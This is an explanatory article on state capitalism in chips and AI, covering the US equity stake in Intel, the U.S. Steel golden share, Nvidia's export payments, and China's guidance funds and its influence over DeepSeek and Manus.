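# State capitalism in AI and semiconductors: the CHIPS Act, US equity stakes and China's civil-military fusion

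## What is state capitalism, and how does it differ from nationalization?

State capitalism is an economic system in which companies compete in markets while the state steers some of them by holding some of their shares, attaching conditions to its money, or bargaining over something they need, such as an export licence. Most of the companies it steers also have private owners. Writers long used the term mainly for countries like China, Russia and Brazil. Since 2025 they have also applied it to the United States, whose government now owns part of the chipmaker Intel and holds a veto over certain decisions at U.S. Steel.

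Definitions of state capitalism vary in breadth. In *Leviathan in Business*, the economists Musacchio and Lazzarini (2012) define it broadly as widespread government influence over the economy through shareholdings, subsidized credit or other privileges for private companies. By that definition, nearly every rich country practises some state capitalism, so it helps to distinguish it from regulation, ordinary industrial policy and nationalization. Regulation sets rules for every company in a class. Ordinary industrial policy favours a whole sector, usually with tax credits or grants that any qualifying company can apply for. Under state capitalism, the government deals with specific companies individually. In nationalization, the state goes further and takes ownership and control of a company, with or without its consent.

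State capitalism is hardest to distinguish from industrial policy. *State Capitalism in America* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) draws the line at whether the government directs individual investment decisions. In its account, the Biden administration funded particular chip and energy companies through open competitions and let them decide where to invest, while the second Trump administration directs the spending of individual companies, outside any economic crisis, to build national champions. This description seems fair, though a grant with enough conditions is already a kind of bargain with one company.

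### Majority owner, minority owner, or neither

Musacchio and Lazzarini distinguish two forms of state capitalism. In the first, the state is the majority investor and controls the company, appointing its board and managers, as with many national oil companies. In the second, the state is a minority investor that supplies capital through development banks, pension funds or sovereign wealth funds and leaves control to others. Both differ from an older model in which the state runs companies as extensions of its own bureaucracy. Their book *Reinventing State Capitalism* calls this model "Leviathan as an entrepreneur". In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, governments hold minority stakes in about a quarter of the companies in which they own shares.

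A state may take a stake in a company because private investors will not fund long, risky projects, or because nobody will build a factory until suppliers and customers commit, and they are waiting for the factory. A less charitable explanation is that politicians use public capital to reward allies and then cover the losses. There is some evidence that minority stakes avoid the worst of this. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio) found that stakes held by Brazil's development bank raised the returns on assets of listed Brazilian companies. However, the paper presents such stakes as a remedy for gaps in a country's market institutions, and the United States has the deepest capital markets in the world, so the result may not apply there.

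According to the Council on Foreign Relations, recent American practice fits neither form. The government holds small stakes, which would normally make it a passive investor, but it behaves like an activist one. It also brokers deals between companies and charges for access to markets. For example, the AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for relief from export controls.

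The contrast with the passive minority investor is overdrawn, because Musacchio and Lazzarini's own examples include an active one. Brazil's development bank and the pension funds of its state companies each held a minority of the mining company Vale, but together they had more than half of the controlling shares. In 2009 President Lula publicly pressed Vale to invest in Brazilian steel mills and buy Brazilian ships. Its private shareholders eventually gave way, and in April 2011 the board dismissed the chief executive. The American case looks new because much of the government's leverage comes from powers it has whether or not it owns shares, such as tariffs, export controls and the review of foreign takeovers, while in Brazil the leverage came largely from shareholder votes.

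The libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, prefers "state corporatism" to "state capitalism" and describes the Intel deal as partial nationalization. Its complaint about political favour is serious, but "partial nationalization" blurs the distinction between ownership and control, since a government can own a tenth of a company without controlling it, or control a company it doesn't own.

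### Seven methods, four questions

A government can steer a company in several ways, ranging roughly from the least control to the most. Useful questions about each are who pays, who gains, who decides, and whether the company can refuse.

| Method | Who pays? | Who gains? | Who decides? | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional grant | The state | The company, unless it must share returns above an agreed level | The company, within the conditions | Yes, by giving up the money |
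| Purchase contract | The state, as customer | The company earns the profit; the state gets the goods | The company, though the state sets quantity and specification | Usually; less easily if the state is its main customer |
| Minority stake | The state, in cash or in aid it had already promised | All shareholders, in proportion | Board and managers; the state has whatever votes the deal gives it | Formally yes |
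| Warrant (a right to buy new shares at a fixed price) | Nobody at first; the state pays if it uses the right | The state, if the shares rise above the fixed price | Board and managers | Formally yes, before signing |
| Golden share | Almost nobody | Nobody, in money | The state on named matters, the company on the rest | Only by giving up what the state offers in return |
| Compulsory order | The company, unless the state compensates it | Depends on the order | The state | No, except in court |
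| Full ownership | The state, which also takes on the losses | The state | The state or managers it appoints | Not if the legislature acts |

The ranking is rough. It places warrants above ordinary shares, even though a warrant carries no vote until the state exercises it, because some warrants take effect only if a stated event occurs, such as the sale of a division. The new shares would then dilute the other shareholders' stakes, so the warrant makes that one decision expensive for them and gives the state influence over it.

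British Steel shows the difference between the last two methods in the table. The government first took control through a compulsory order. The company's Chinese owner, Jingye, said in a statement carried by AAP that Parliament passed an emergency law within six hours on 12 April 2025, and that the government's control left Jingye a shareholder with no say and no economic benefit. The state took ownership fifteen months later, on 16 July 2026, as Muvija M and Khushi reported in *Britain nationalises British Steel to protect domestic steelmaking* (2026). An independent assessor will decide on compensation, which the government said might be nothing, according to Naharnet's *UK nationalizes struggling British Steel* (2026).

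The last column of the table describes the law, but practice can be harsher. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that companies can realistically refuse a suggestion from a government with so much power over their business. For example, a chipmaker that declines to sell shares to the state still depends on it for export licences.

### General Motors and U.S. Steel

Two American cases show how separate ownership and control can be. In 2009 General Motors was running out of cash and could not borrow privately. The US government put in $50.2 billion from its financial-crisis fund and received 60.8 percent of the reorganized company. It sold the shares between late 2010 and December 2013 for $27.50 to $38.32 each, but needed more than $45 to break even. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*, puts the loss at $11.2 billion,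 or $10.5 billion after income from the investment. The public bore that loss and would have gained if the shares had done better.

A shareholder with 60.8 percent of a company can normally run it as it likes, but the Obama administration promised not to. Under the rules in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2009), the government would stay out of daily operations, put no government employees on the board, vote only on core matters such as the choice of directors, and sell its stake as soon as practicable. The White House said, more concretely, that the company itself would decide matters such as where to open a new plant.

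This restraint came late, though. In the spring of 2009, before the new company existed and when the government was only a lender, the administration removed the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and rejected the company's first recovery plan. The plan it accepted closed eleven facilities and idled three more. The Treasury then chose most of the first directors. The government therefore used its greatest power over General Motors before it owned any shares in the new company. That power came from its loans, which the company could not replace with private credit. General Motors could legally have refused the government's terms, but it would have had to go through bankruptcy without the government's money.

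U.S. Steel is nearly the opposite case. In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it for nearly $15 billion and promised to invest another $11 billion. The US government paid nothing and received a single "golden share". According to press reports summarized by the law firm Cravath, the government cannot sell the share and gets no economic benefit from it. Lawyers told S&P Global that the arrangement was unprecedented in a review of a foreign takeover; golden shares are more common in Europe.

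The government obtained a long list of vetoes over U.S. Steel without paying for them. The Associated Press, in *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025), found in securities filings that the company needs consent to close or idle plants, move production or jobs abroad, change its name or headquarters, buy American competitors, or cut the promised investment. That consent must come from Donald Trump or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. The White House answered that the share belongs to whoever is president, but the charter names Trump. The government can also appoint a director, and Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, gave the seat to a Commerce Department lawyer, an appointment that the rules for General Motors would have barred.

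Nippon Steel could refuse these terms only by giving up the purchase. The presidential order *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* prohibited the takeover unless the companies signed a security agreement that matched the government's draft.

In September 2025, within three months of the government gaining its veto, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, which employs about 800 people. It then reversed itself and said the supply of slabs would continue indefinitely. The White House said it had blocked the move by threatening to use the golden share, according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing Steel* (2025). U.S. Steel would not discuss that claim, so the only evidence for it is the White House's word and the timing, which fits.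 The golden share's protection ends in 2027 for Granite City and in 2035 for the company's other plants.

When the US government owned 60.8 percent of General Motors, it promised to let the managers decide where to locate plants. Yet it apparently kept a U.S. Steel plant running with a single share that had no monetary value. The size of a stake is a good guide to who bears the losses, but who makes the decisions depends more on the terms of the deal. The full U.S. Steel agreement is not public.

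### When governments buy shares

As was typical at the time, the government bought shares in General Motors in an emergency and later sold them. *Equity Stakes* (Sancho, 2026) examines 704 purchases of company shares by governments worldwide between 2008 and 2025, using records from Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors government intervention in markets. The yearly average rose from 23 in 2009–2019 to 72 in 2020–2025. The peaks coincided with shocks: European bank rescues in 2009, bailouts in South Africa in 2019, the pandemic in 2020 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022–23.

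In 2025, governments bought stakes in companies without such a shock. The United States bought into Intel and two mining companies, MP Materials and Lithium Americas, after making at most one such purchase in the previous fifteen years. Britain bought into a lithium company and Brazil into a maker of electric aircraft. The governments chose these companies for what they make, not to rescue them as in 2009. *America Incorporated* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025) draws the same contrast for the United States, where earlier stakes came out of emergencies and governments planned from the start to unwind them.

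China had moved in this direction earlier. Sancho records 22 Chinese purchases between 2020 and 2025, of which 91 percent were in strategic technologies and 59 percent in semiconductors. Some went through guidance funds, which the state starts with its own money. The real number is probably much higher, since Sancho finds that governments disclose little about such deals. The data also count transactions rather than dollars, so Brazil's $14 million investment counts as much as the stake in Intel, and one unusual year is weak evidence of a trend. Sancho leaves open whether the practice will become routine. Still, the counting method is unlikely to explain the change in the kind of company that governments buy.

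The Trump administration explains its state capitalism as a response to China. *U.S. State Capitalism as a Response to Chinese State Capitalism* (2025), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, recounts an interview in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was given examples of state capitalism. He did not reject the description and argued that the country had to answer the Chinese risk. He gave the example of antibiotics, which the United States could hardly ask China to supply during a conflict, and the argument is at least as strong for chips.

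### Why chips draw governments in

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and running it for millions of users takes many more. Thousands of specialized chips in a data centre do this work together. The more transistors, or tiny switches, a manufacturer can fit on a chip, the more calculations the chip can do with the same amount of electricity. A developer with older chips can still train models, but it needs more chips, power and time. How quickly AI developers advance therefore depends in large part on their access to the newest chips.

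Most companies that design such chips do not make them. Nvidia, the leading designer, sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry builds each chip layer by layer on a disc of silicon, projecting patterns of light onto it and etching away material. The process takes hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust can ruin the result. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, and much of the skill lies in raising the share of chips that work. Only three companies compete at or near this level: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel. TSMC is well ahead and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.

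China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war or blockade could cut off the world's supply of advanced chips, and no other country could replace it for years. Each chip designer still has good reason to keep buying from TSMC, whose process is the best, and little reason to pay extra for a second source that would mainly protect everyone else. A rival foundry faces a problem that Musacchio and Lazzarini describe in other industries. It needs large customers before it can afford to perfect its process, but those customers want to see the process work before they sign. American capital markets are deep enough to fund a plant that has orders, but investors are much less willing to fund one that doesn't. The US government set out to fill this gap, at first with grants.

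## How did CHIPS Act grants turn into a government stake in Intel?

The CHIPS Act, which became law in August 2022, provided more than $52 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion in grants for companies that build plants in the United States. A chip plant costs more to build and run there than in rival countries, and Congress meant the grants to narrow the gap, as the technology think tank ITIF explains in *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025).

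Intel became the largest beneficiary. It had lost its lead in chipmaking to TSMC by 2017, and in 2021 it announced a foundry business, which needed huge investments in new plants. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit against the company's directors and the Commerce Department, describes the two awards that followed. In September 2024 the government promised Intel up to $3 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make defence and intelligence chips in a special facility. That November the Commerce Department agreed to grant it up to $7.8 billion for plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon.

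The larger grant came with conditions. The department paid in instalments as Intel reached agreed milestones, and it could stop paying if Intel missed a deadline for completing a project. Under an upside-sharing agreement, Intel owed the department a percentage of any cash a project generated above an agreed level. The department's general rules capped such payments at 75 percent of a grant, or about $5.9 billion in Intel's case. The Act also barred recipients from significantly expanding chip production in China for ten years. Within these conditions, Intel made the decisions.

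By the end of June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion and had applied for another $850 million that it had already earned.

### The demand for shares

In March 2025 Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and urged Congress to get rid of it. Congress left it in place, but Trump set up an office in the Commerce Department to negotiate "much better deals", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that he might withhold promised grants. Intel was in a poor position to resist. It had lost $19 billion in 2024, and its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was slowing construction in Ohio.

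On 7 August 2025 Trump wrote that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately" (Newsio, 2025). His complaint was about Tan's ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later. By Trump's account, he suggested at the meeting that the United States should be given 10 percent of Intel, and Tan said he would consider it.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on court documents from Paisner's lawsuit, that a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could decline but said that rejection would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill would be useful to Intel, for instance in its dealings with customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive.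 Two days later, on 22 August, the directors approved the deal.

Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out the threat. The notes of Shapiro's call are fairly strong evidence of it, because Intel made them at the time, before anyone had sued.

An administration official said that chipmakers increasing their American investments, such as TSMC and Micron, would not have to offer shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Won’t Seek Equity From Chipmakers With US Investment Plans* (2025). Intel was cutting back, so it had less to offer in place of shares.

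### The price of the shares

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a report that listed companies file after major events, describes the exchange of grants for shares. The government received 274.6 million new shares, at $20.74 each, for the remaining $5.695 billion of the main grant. Intel put another 158.7 million shares into escrow for $3.175 billion of Secure Enclave money, to be released at $20 each as the payments arrive. In total, the government agreed to provide $8.87 billion for 433.3 million shares, an average of $20.47 each. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each, so the government's price was about a fifth lower.

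The deal gave the government about 9 percent of Intel. Intel called it a 9.9 percent stake because it divided the new shares by the number outstanding before the deal. The stake has since fallen to a little over 8 percent because Intel's shares outstanding had risen to 5,044 million by July 2026, according to Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

Trump said the United States had paid nothing. A letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, described some of his remarks about the deal as "fantastical claims". The government spent no money beyond what it had already promised, but Intel had expected to receive that money without issuing shares. Its existing shareholders in effect gave up $11 billion of stock for $8.87 billion of aid, though they got the aid sooner and with fewer conditions.

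The escrow arrangement can reward the government for not paying Intel. If the period for Secure Enclave payments ends with shares still in escrow, the government receives half of them for free and Intel cancels the rest, whatever the reason for the missing payments. For every two escrowed shares, the government can either pay $40 and get both or pay nothing and get one, so it does better by not paying when a share is worth less than $40, as it was at signing. This may never matter, since the government wants the chips and has agreed to pay when Intel meets the programme's terms.

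### Votes and warrants

The government's Intel shares carry votes, but it must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others. It has no board seat and no special right to information. Lutnick had earlier described a plan for non-voting shares, according to an Ars Technica report reposted in Slashdot's *Trump Confirms US Is Seeking 10% Stake In Intel*, and some later press reports wrongly called the shares non-voting.

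The agreement allows three exceptions, besides any vote that the law requires. The government may vote as it likes on:

- actions that would violate the agreement or the warrants;
- attempts to end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government;
- proposals that would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

These exceptions mostly protect the deal itself, but the one for Intel's relationship with the government can be interpreted broadly, because the government largely determines how good that relationship is. In ordinary votes, the arrangement strengthens the directors against dissenting shareholders. Paisner argues that this gave the directors a personal reason to approve the deal.

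The warrants could affect whether Intel gives up control of its foundry business. They let the government buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of that business falls below 51 percent within five years of the deal. If the government bought all these shares, Intel would receive only $4.8 billion for them.

If Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry business when its shares traded at $56.28, their closing price on 6 November 2026, its 5,044 million outstanding shares would be worth $283.9 billion. If the government then paid $4.8 billion for new shares, bringing the total to 5,285 million, each share would be worth $54.63, a fall of $1.65, or 2.9 percent. The other shareholders would lose about $7.6 billion to the government. At Intel's record price of $140.94, reached in June 2026, they would lose about $25 billion. These estimates exclude any effect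 of the foundry sale itself on the share price.

The warrants would do little to keep the foundry inside Intel if the shares traded below $20, because they would then be worth nothing. That is likely to be when a struggling Intel would most want to get rid of the foundry.

### What the government gave up

The deal closed on 27 August 2025, and Intel received the full $5.695 billion that day. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the changes to the original grant agreement.

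| Term | November 2024 agreement | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In instalments, on milestones | Remaining money paid at once |
| State's share of gains | A percentage of each project's cash above an agreed level | Shares in the whole company |
| Workforce conditions | Set by the agreement | Only what the law requires |
| Dividends and share buybacks | No use of grant money | Unchanged |
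| Expansion in China | Restricted | Unchanged |
| Joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Restricted | Unchanged |

The government also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid Intel or to share in any resulting profits. Intel had to certify that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, about as much as the entire grant, so the money was not for plants it had yet to start. But the government lost its financial leverage over what Intel builds next and gained no contractual power to replace it. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government's golden share lets it veto plant closures.

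ITIF objected before the signing that taking shares would undermine the purpose of the grants. A grant makes a plant cheaper for its owner, while selling shares only raises cash in exchange for part of the company. Intel acknowledged in its filing that its business will no longer benefit from the lower operating costs that the grants would have made possible. However, the deal immediately gave Intel $5.7 billion when it was short of cash.

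### Did the policy work?

The stake has been very profitable on paper. In *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, Phillips (2026) puts its value at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November. Even after that drop, the government was about $15.5 billion ahead.

These figures include the escrowed shares, which become the government's only as it makes the Secure Enclave payments. The 274.6 million shares it received at closing were worth $15.5 billion in November, a gain of $9.8 billion. The value of its full holding depends on how many escrowed shares Intel has since released. The government has been free to sell since late August 2026, but only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells shares to many investors. Such a sale would be hard to miss, and none had become public by early November.

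The policy aimed to secure an American company that could make advanced chips for others, so a profit on the stake would not by itself show that it worked, just as the loss on General Motors did not show that its rescue failed. Intel's recent results are encouraging but don't settle whether the policy worked. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that foundry revenue rose 58 percent to $6.7 billion in the third quarter, but that figure includes sales to Intel's own divisions. Data-centre revenue rose 78 percent to $7.3 billion, and Tan said demand for Intel's processors remained strong. Both are good signs for sales of Intel's own chips, but they don't show that it is winning foundry customers.

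The share price is an even weaker guide. Shares in the chip companies Arm and Marvell also reached record highs in June 2026 and then fell by 60 and 55 percent, which suggests that much of Intel's rise came from general enthusiasm about AI. Intel's shares fell 29 percent in one day after it issued a weak forecast in October. Investors then sued, accusing the company of hiding the effects of a slowdown in personal computers, according to Claims Journal's *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge* (2026).

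A better argument for the deal is that government backing attracted partners to Intel. In September 2025, less than a month after the deal closed, Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel (Fortune, 2025). Shapiro had suggested that the administration's goodwill would help Intel win customers, so the argument is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show that the government brought Nvidia in. And since the government had already promised Intel the money, the deal should be compared with paying it as grants.

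### Other stakes and Nvidia's payments

The Commerce Department has kept using chip money this way. In December 2025 it signed a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a chip technology startup chaired by former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Take $150 Million Stake in Chip Startup Led by Gelsinger* (2025). In 2026 the government extended the approach to quantum computing companies.

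The government receives money from Nvidia without investing in the company. The 15 percent payment Nvidia agreed to in August 2025 covered its H20 chip. In December 2025, Trump announced that the government would take 25 percent on the more powerful H200. In January 2026, the administration imposed the charge as a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going abroad. A tariff is easier to defend in court than a charge on exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

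Export controls are supposed to keep dangerous technology from a rival. Once the government earns money from each licence, it has a financial reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse on security grounds.

### Fairness, political pressure and the law

The main defence of the Intel deal is that taxpayers who fund a company should share its gains. Lutnick said that Biden had meant to give the money away, whereas Trump had obtained "equity for the American people" in return, according to a press report reprinted by CDA (2025), a debating association. CTech reported that a White House spokesperson said Trump was seeking "the best bargain for the American taxpayer". Senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump, also supported the plan.

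The principle is reasonable, but Biden's grant to Intel already included upside sharing. Shares differ because their return has no cap and depends on the whole company's performance. At November's price, the government's paper gain was well above the $5.9 billion that upside sharing could have brought in. But the government could also lose money on its shares if Intel's laptop chip business slumps.

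Critics worry more about how such deals affect companies' decisions. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute described the pressure on Intel as coercion, in remarks carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“不要以为这是谈判”，美媒曝光特朗普政府入股英特尔内幕* (2026). He argued that companies start putting political necessity ahead of what is best for the business or its shareholders. A former Commerce official said the department had stopped asking whether a deal would create jobs or make the country more competitive, and now asked only whether the company would pay the government in cash.

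凤凰网 also reported that in November 2026 Trump claimed to have persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Nvidia did not comment. If the claim is true, it supports Lincicome's concern about political influence.

Another complaint, made by the Council on Foreign Relations, is that the administration has disclosed few details of how its equity deals work. More is known about the Intel deal, because Intel is a listed company and had to publish the main terms. But the Secure Enclave terms, which determine when the government receives more than a third of its stake, remain confidential. A private startup like xLight has no comparable duty to publish its agreements.

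The legal basis for the stakes is also in doubt. The Council on Foreign Relations says the administration relies on the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act (which supports industries needed for national defence) and other supply-chain laws. Earlier administrations used these laws for grants, loans and other aid that did not dilute shareholders. It is unclear whether the power to attach conditions to a grant includes the power to demand part of the company. Lawyers doubted this from the start, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Intel warned that a later government or a court could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

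Paisner argues in his lawsuit that only Congress can authorize the government to become part-owner of a listed company, and that neither the CHIPS Act nor any other law does so. He also says that Intel got nothing meaningful in return for the shares, which he wants the court to cancel.

Paisner sued in a Delaware state court in March 2026. The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Justia's docket for *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that the department and Intel's directors both asked the judge in May to dismiss the case.

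The court has not yet ruled on whether the government may own the shares, and the case may end without an answer. Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf, which normally requires a shareholder to ask the board to act first. He did not ask, arguing that directors who had approved the deal under threat could not judge it independently. If the judge disagrees, the lawsuit could fail for that reason alone. The court will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

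## How does China direct its chip and AI companies, and what does civil-military fusion add?

The Chinese government was buying shares in chip companies, usually through guidance funds, more than a decade before the US government bought into Intel. It can also steer companies it has never funded. Civil-military fusion is a separate policy, meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. A Chinese company can take state money without doing any military work, and it can sell to the military without a state shareholder.

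### Guidance funds and the Big Fund

A central or local government agency starts a guidance fund with tax revenue or income from land sales, then looks for partners. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that these partners are often state-owned companies or state banks, even though the official term for them, "social capital", suggests private investors. The agency usually manages the fund and can veto investments. Some funds buy shares in companies directly, but about 73 percent of the money goes through other investment funds first.

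China's government guidance funds usually take stakes too small to give them control, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China’s $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020). Chipmaking is a typical target because its high risks and slow returns put off private investors.

The best-known example is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which the central government started in 2014. It has raised money three times.

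| Round | Size | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan (about $23 billion) | Finance ministry, China Development Bank, state companies such as China Tobacco and China Mobile |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | Finance ministry, state companies, local government funds |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) | Finance ministry, six large state banks |

The fund bought into SMIC, China's largest foundry, and the memory-chip maker YMTC, and later put more money into companies that supply chipmaking equipment and materials. Most of its contributors belong to the state, so the state takes most of its gains and losses. The companies' managers still run them, but the fund has had a nominee on SMIC's board, whereas the US government has none on Intel's.

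In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that manages its investments. Zhao Weiguo, who had run YMTC's former parent company, Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2025. The fund's first round of money had passed through a small circle of officials and executives who knew each other well, and few outsiders could check their choices.

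One company the fund backed, SMIC, did make a phone chip for Huawei in 2023 that was more advanced than American export controls were supposed to allow. It's hard to say how much the fund contributed, because the controls also pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers.

In January 2025 the third round of the Big Fund helped set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. The fund is small compared with what leading AI companies now raise privately. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI startup, raised nearly twice as much in one round in 2026.

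### How well do the funds invest?

Announced totals exaggerate how much the state has to invest. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) counted 1,741 funds in early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, and found that funds often raised much less than they had announced. According to Caixin Global, the funds were worth nearly 4.7 trillion yuan in total at the end of 2019, less than half of that target.

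The best evidence on how the money performs in AI comes from Beraja and colleagues, who combined two investment databases with China's company register and traced the money of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds. By 2023 it had reached 9,623 AI companies, which received $184 billion in total. Government funds put 23 percent of their money into AI, only slightly more than the 21 percent that private funds did.

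The government funds chose companies that looked weaker than those the private funds chose. At the time of investment, the average privately backed company had produced three times as much software as the average government-backed one. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by about 500 percent, growing faster than the privately backed ones. This is evidence against the view that officials simply waste the money or give it to friends.

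However, companies that start small can show high percentage growth while adding few programs. A company that goes from 2 programs to 12 has grown by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 has grown by 400 percent but added more than twice as many. The privately backed companies did end up with more software in total. A count of programs is a poor measure of their quality. These figures also don't prove that the state's money caused the growth, since the funds may have picked companies that would have grown anyway.

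Government money also seems to attract private money. Among AI companies that eventually received both, the government invested first in about 71 percent of cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. Beraja and colleagues take this to mean that private investors value the government's choice more than its cash. That makes sense in China, where a company's prospects depend heavily on policy, though private investors may also want the connections that come with a state shareholder. The paper leaves open whether the returns justify the cost.

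In January 2025 the central government told local governments to stop setting up funds to lure companies from one another, and it restricted new county-level funds. It also told them not to judge a fund by its loss on a single investment. Officials who fear punishment for any loss tend to avoid the young companies that the funds are supposed to help.

### Golden shares and party committees

The state also holds some very small stakes that carry special rights. In 2020 a state investor bought 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. Weibo disclosed that the investor could appoint a director and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. State investors bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, which gave them one of its three board seats, and 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. As at U.S. Steel, these golden shares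 give the state far more influence than its investment alone would.

The state took these shares in ByteDance and Alibaba mainly to control news and video. The two companies have since become two of China's leading AI developers, but the shares are not evidence that the state chooses what models they train. The state had power over both companies even before it owned shares, because internet companies in China need licences to operate.

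Communist Party committees are much more common. The party's rules call for a party organization in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires employers to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but a private company's committee has no formal right to do so. It may do little beyond organizing meetings, or it may be a useful channel to officials, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

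### DeepSeek and the limits of ownership

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company had no government guidance fund among its owners when it became famous for models that came close to the best American ones. Its success is hard to reconcile with the view that the Chinese state built the country's AI industry.

DeepSeek started taking outside money in 2026. Its founder, Liang, kept control by leading the first round himself, Jiang (2026) reported that June in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The second round, later that year, raised nearly $16 billion and brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

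The state investors' stakes in DeepSeek are small. The new investors hold 17.3 percent of the company through a partnership, according to company records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The state-owned phone company China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, a broker whose largest shareholder is a state-owned group, each contributed about 7.7 percent of the partnership's money, so each holds roughly 1.3 percent of DeepSeek, worth about $1.2 billion. China Telecom, also state-owned, contributed less, and the private internet company Tencent contributed more than any of them. DeepSeek has not published the terms, so the state investors could have special rights, as in Weibo's subsidiary, though no public evidence suggests they do.

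The state was already restricting travel by DeepSeek's staff before these investors arrived. Leading AI specialists at private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now need official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that the restrictions began at DeepSeek and that some researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers. By September the restrictions also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

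These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but several reports over four months describe the same tightening. The restrictions make it harder for DeepSeek's researchers to take their knowledge to a foreign competitor, and the state spends almost nothing on them. They don't give officials a say in what DeepSeek builds, but a founder whose family needs permission to leave the country has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government.

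### Meta's purchase of Manus

Moving abroad may not put a Chinese company out of the state's reach, as the case of Manus shows. In March 2025, Butterfly Effect, a company with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. After the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million investment that May, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. The move got it around American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, as China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains.

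Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion in December 2025. The following spring, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. In August 2026 Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had generated since the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), called it a rare unwinding of a large international technology deal.

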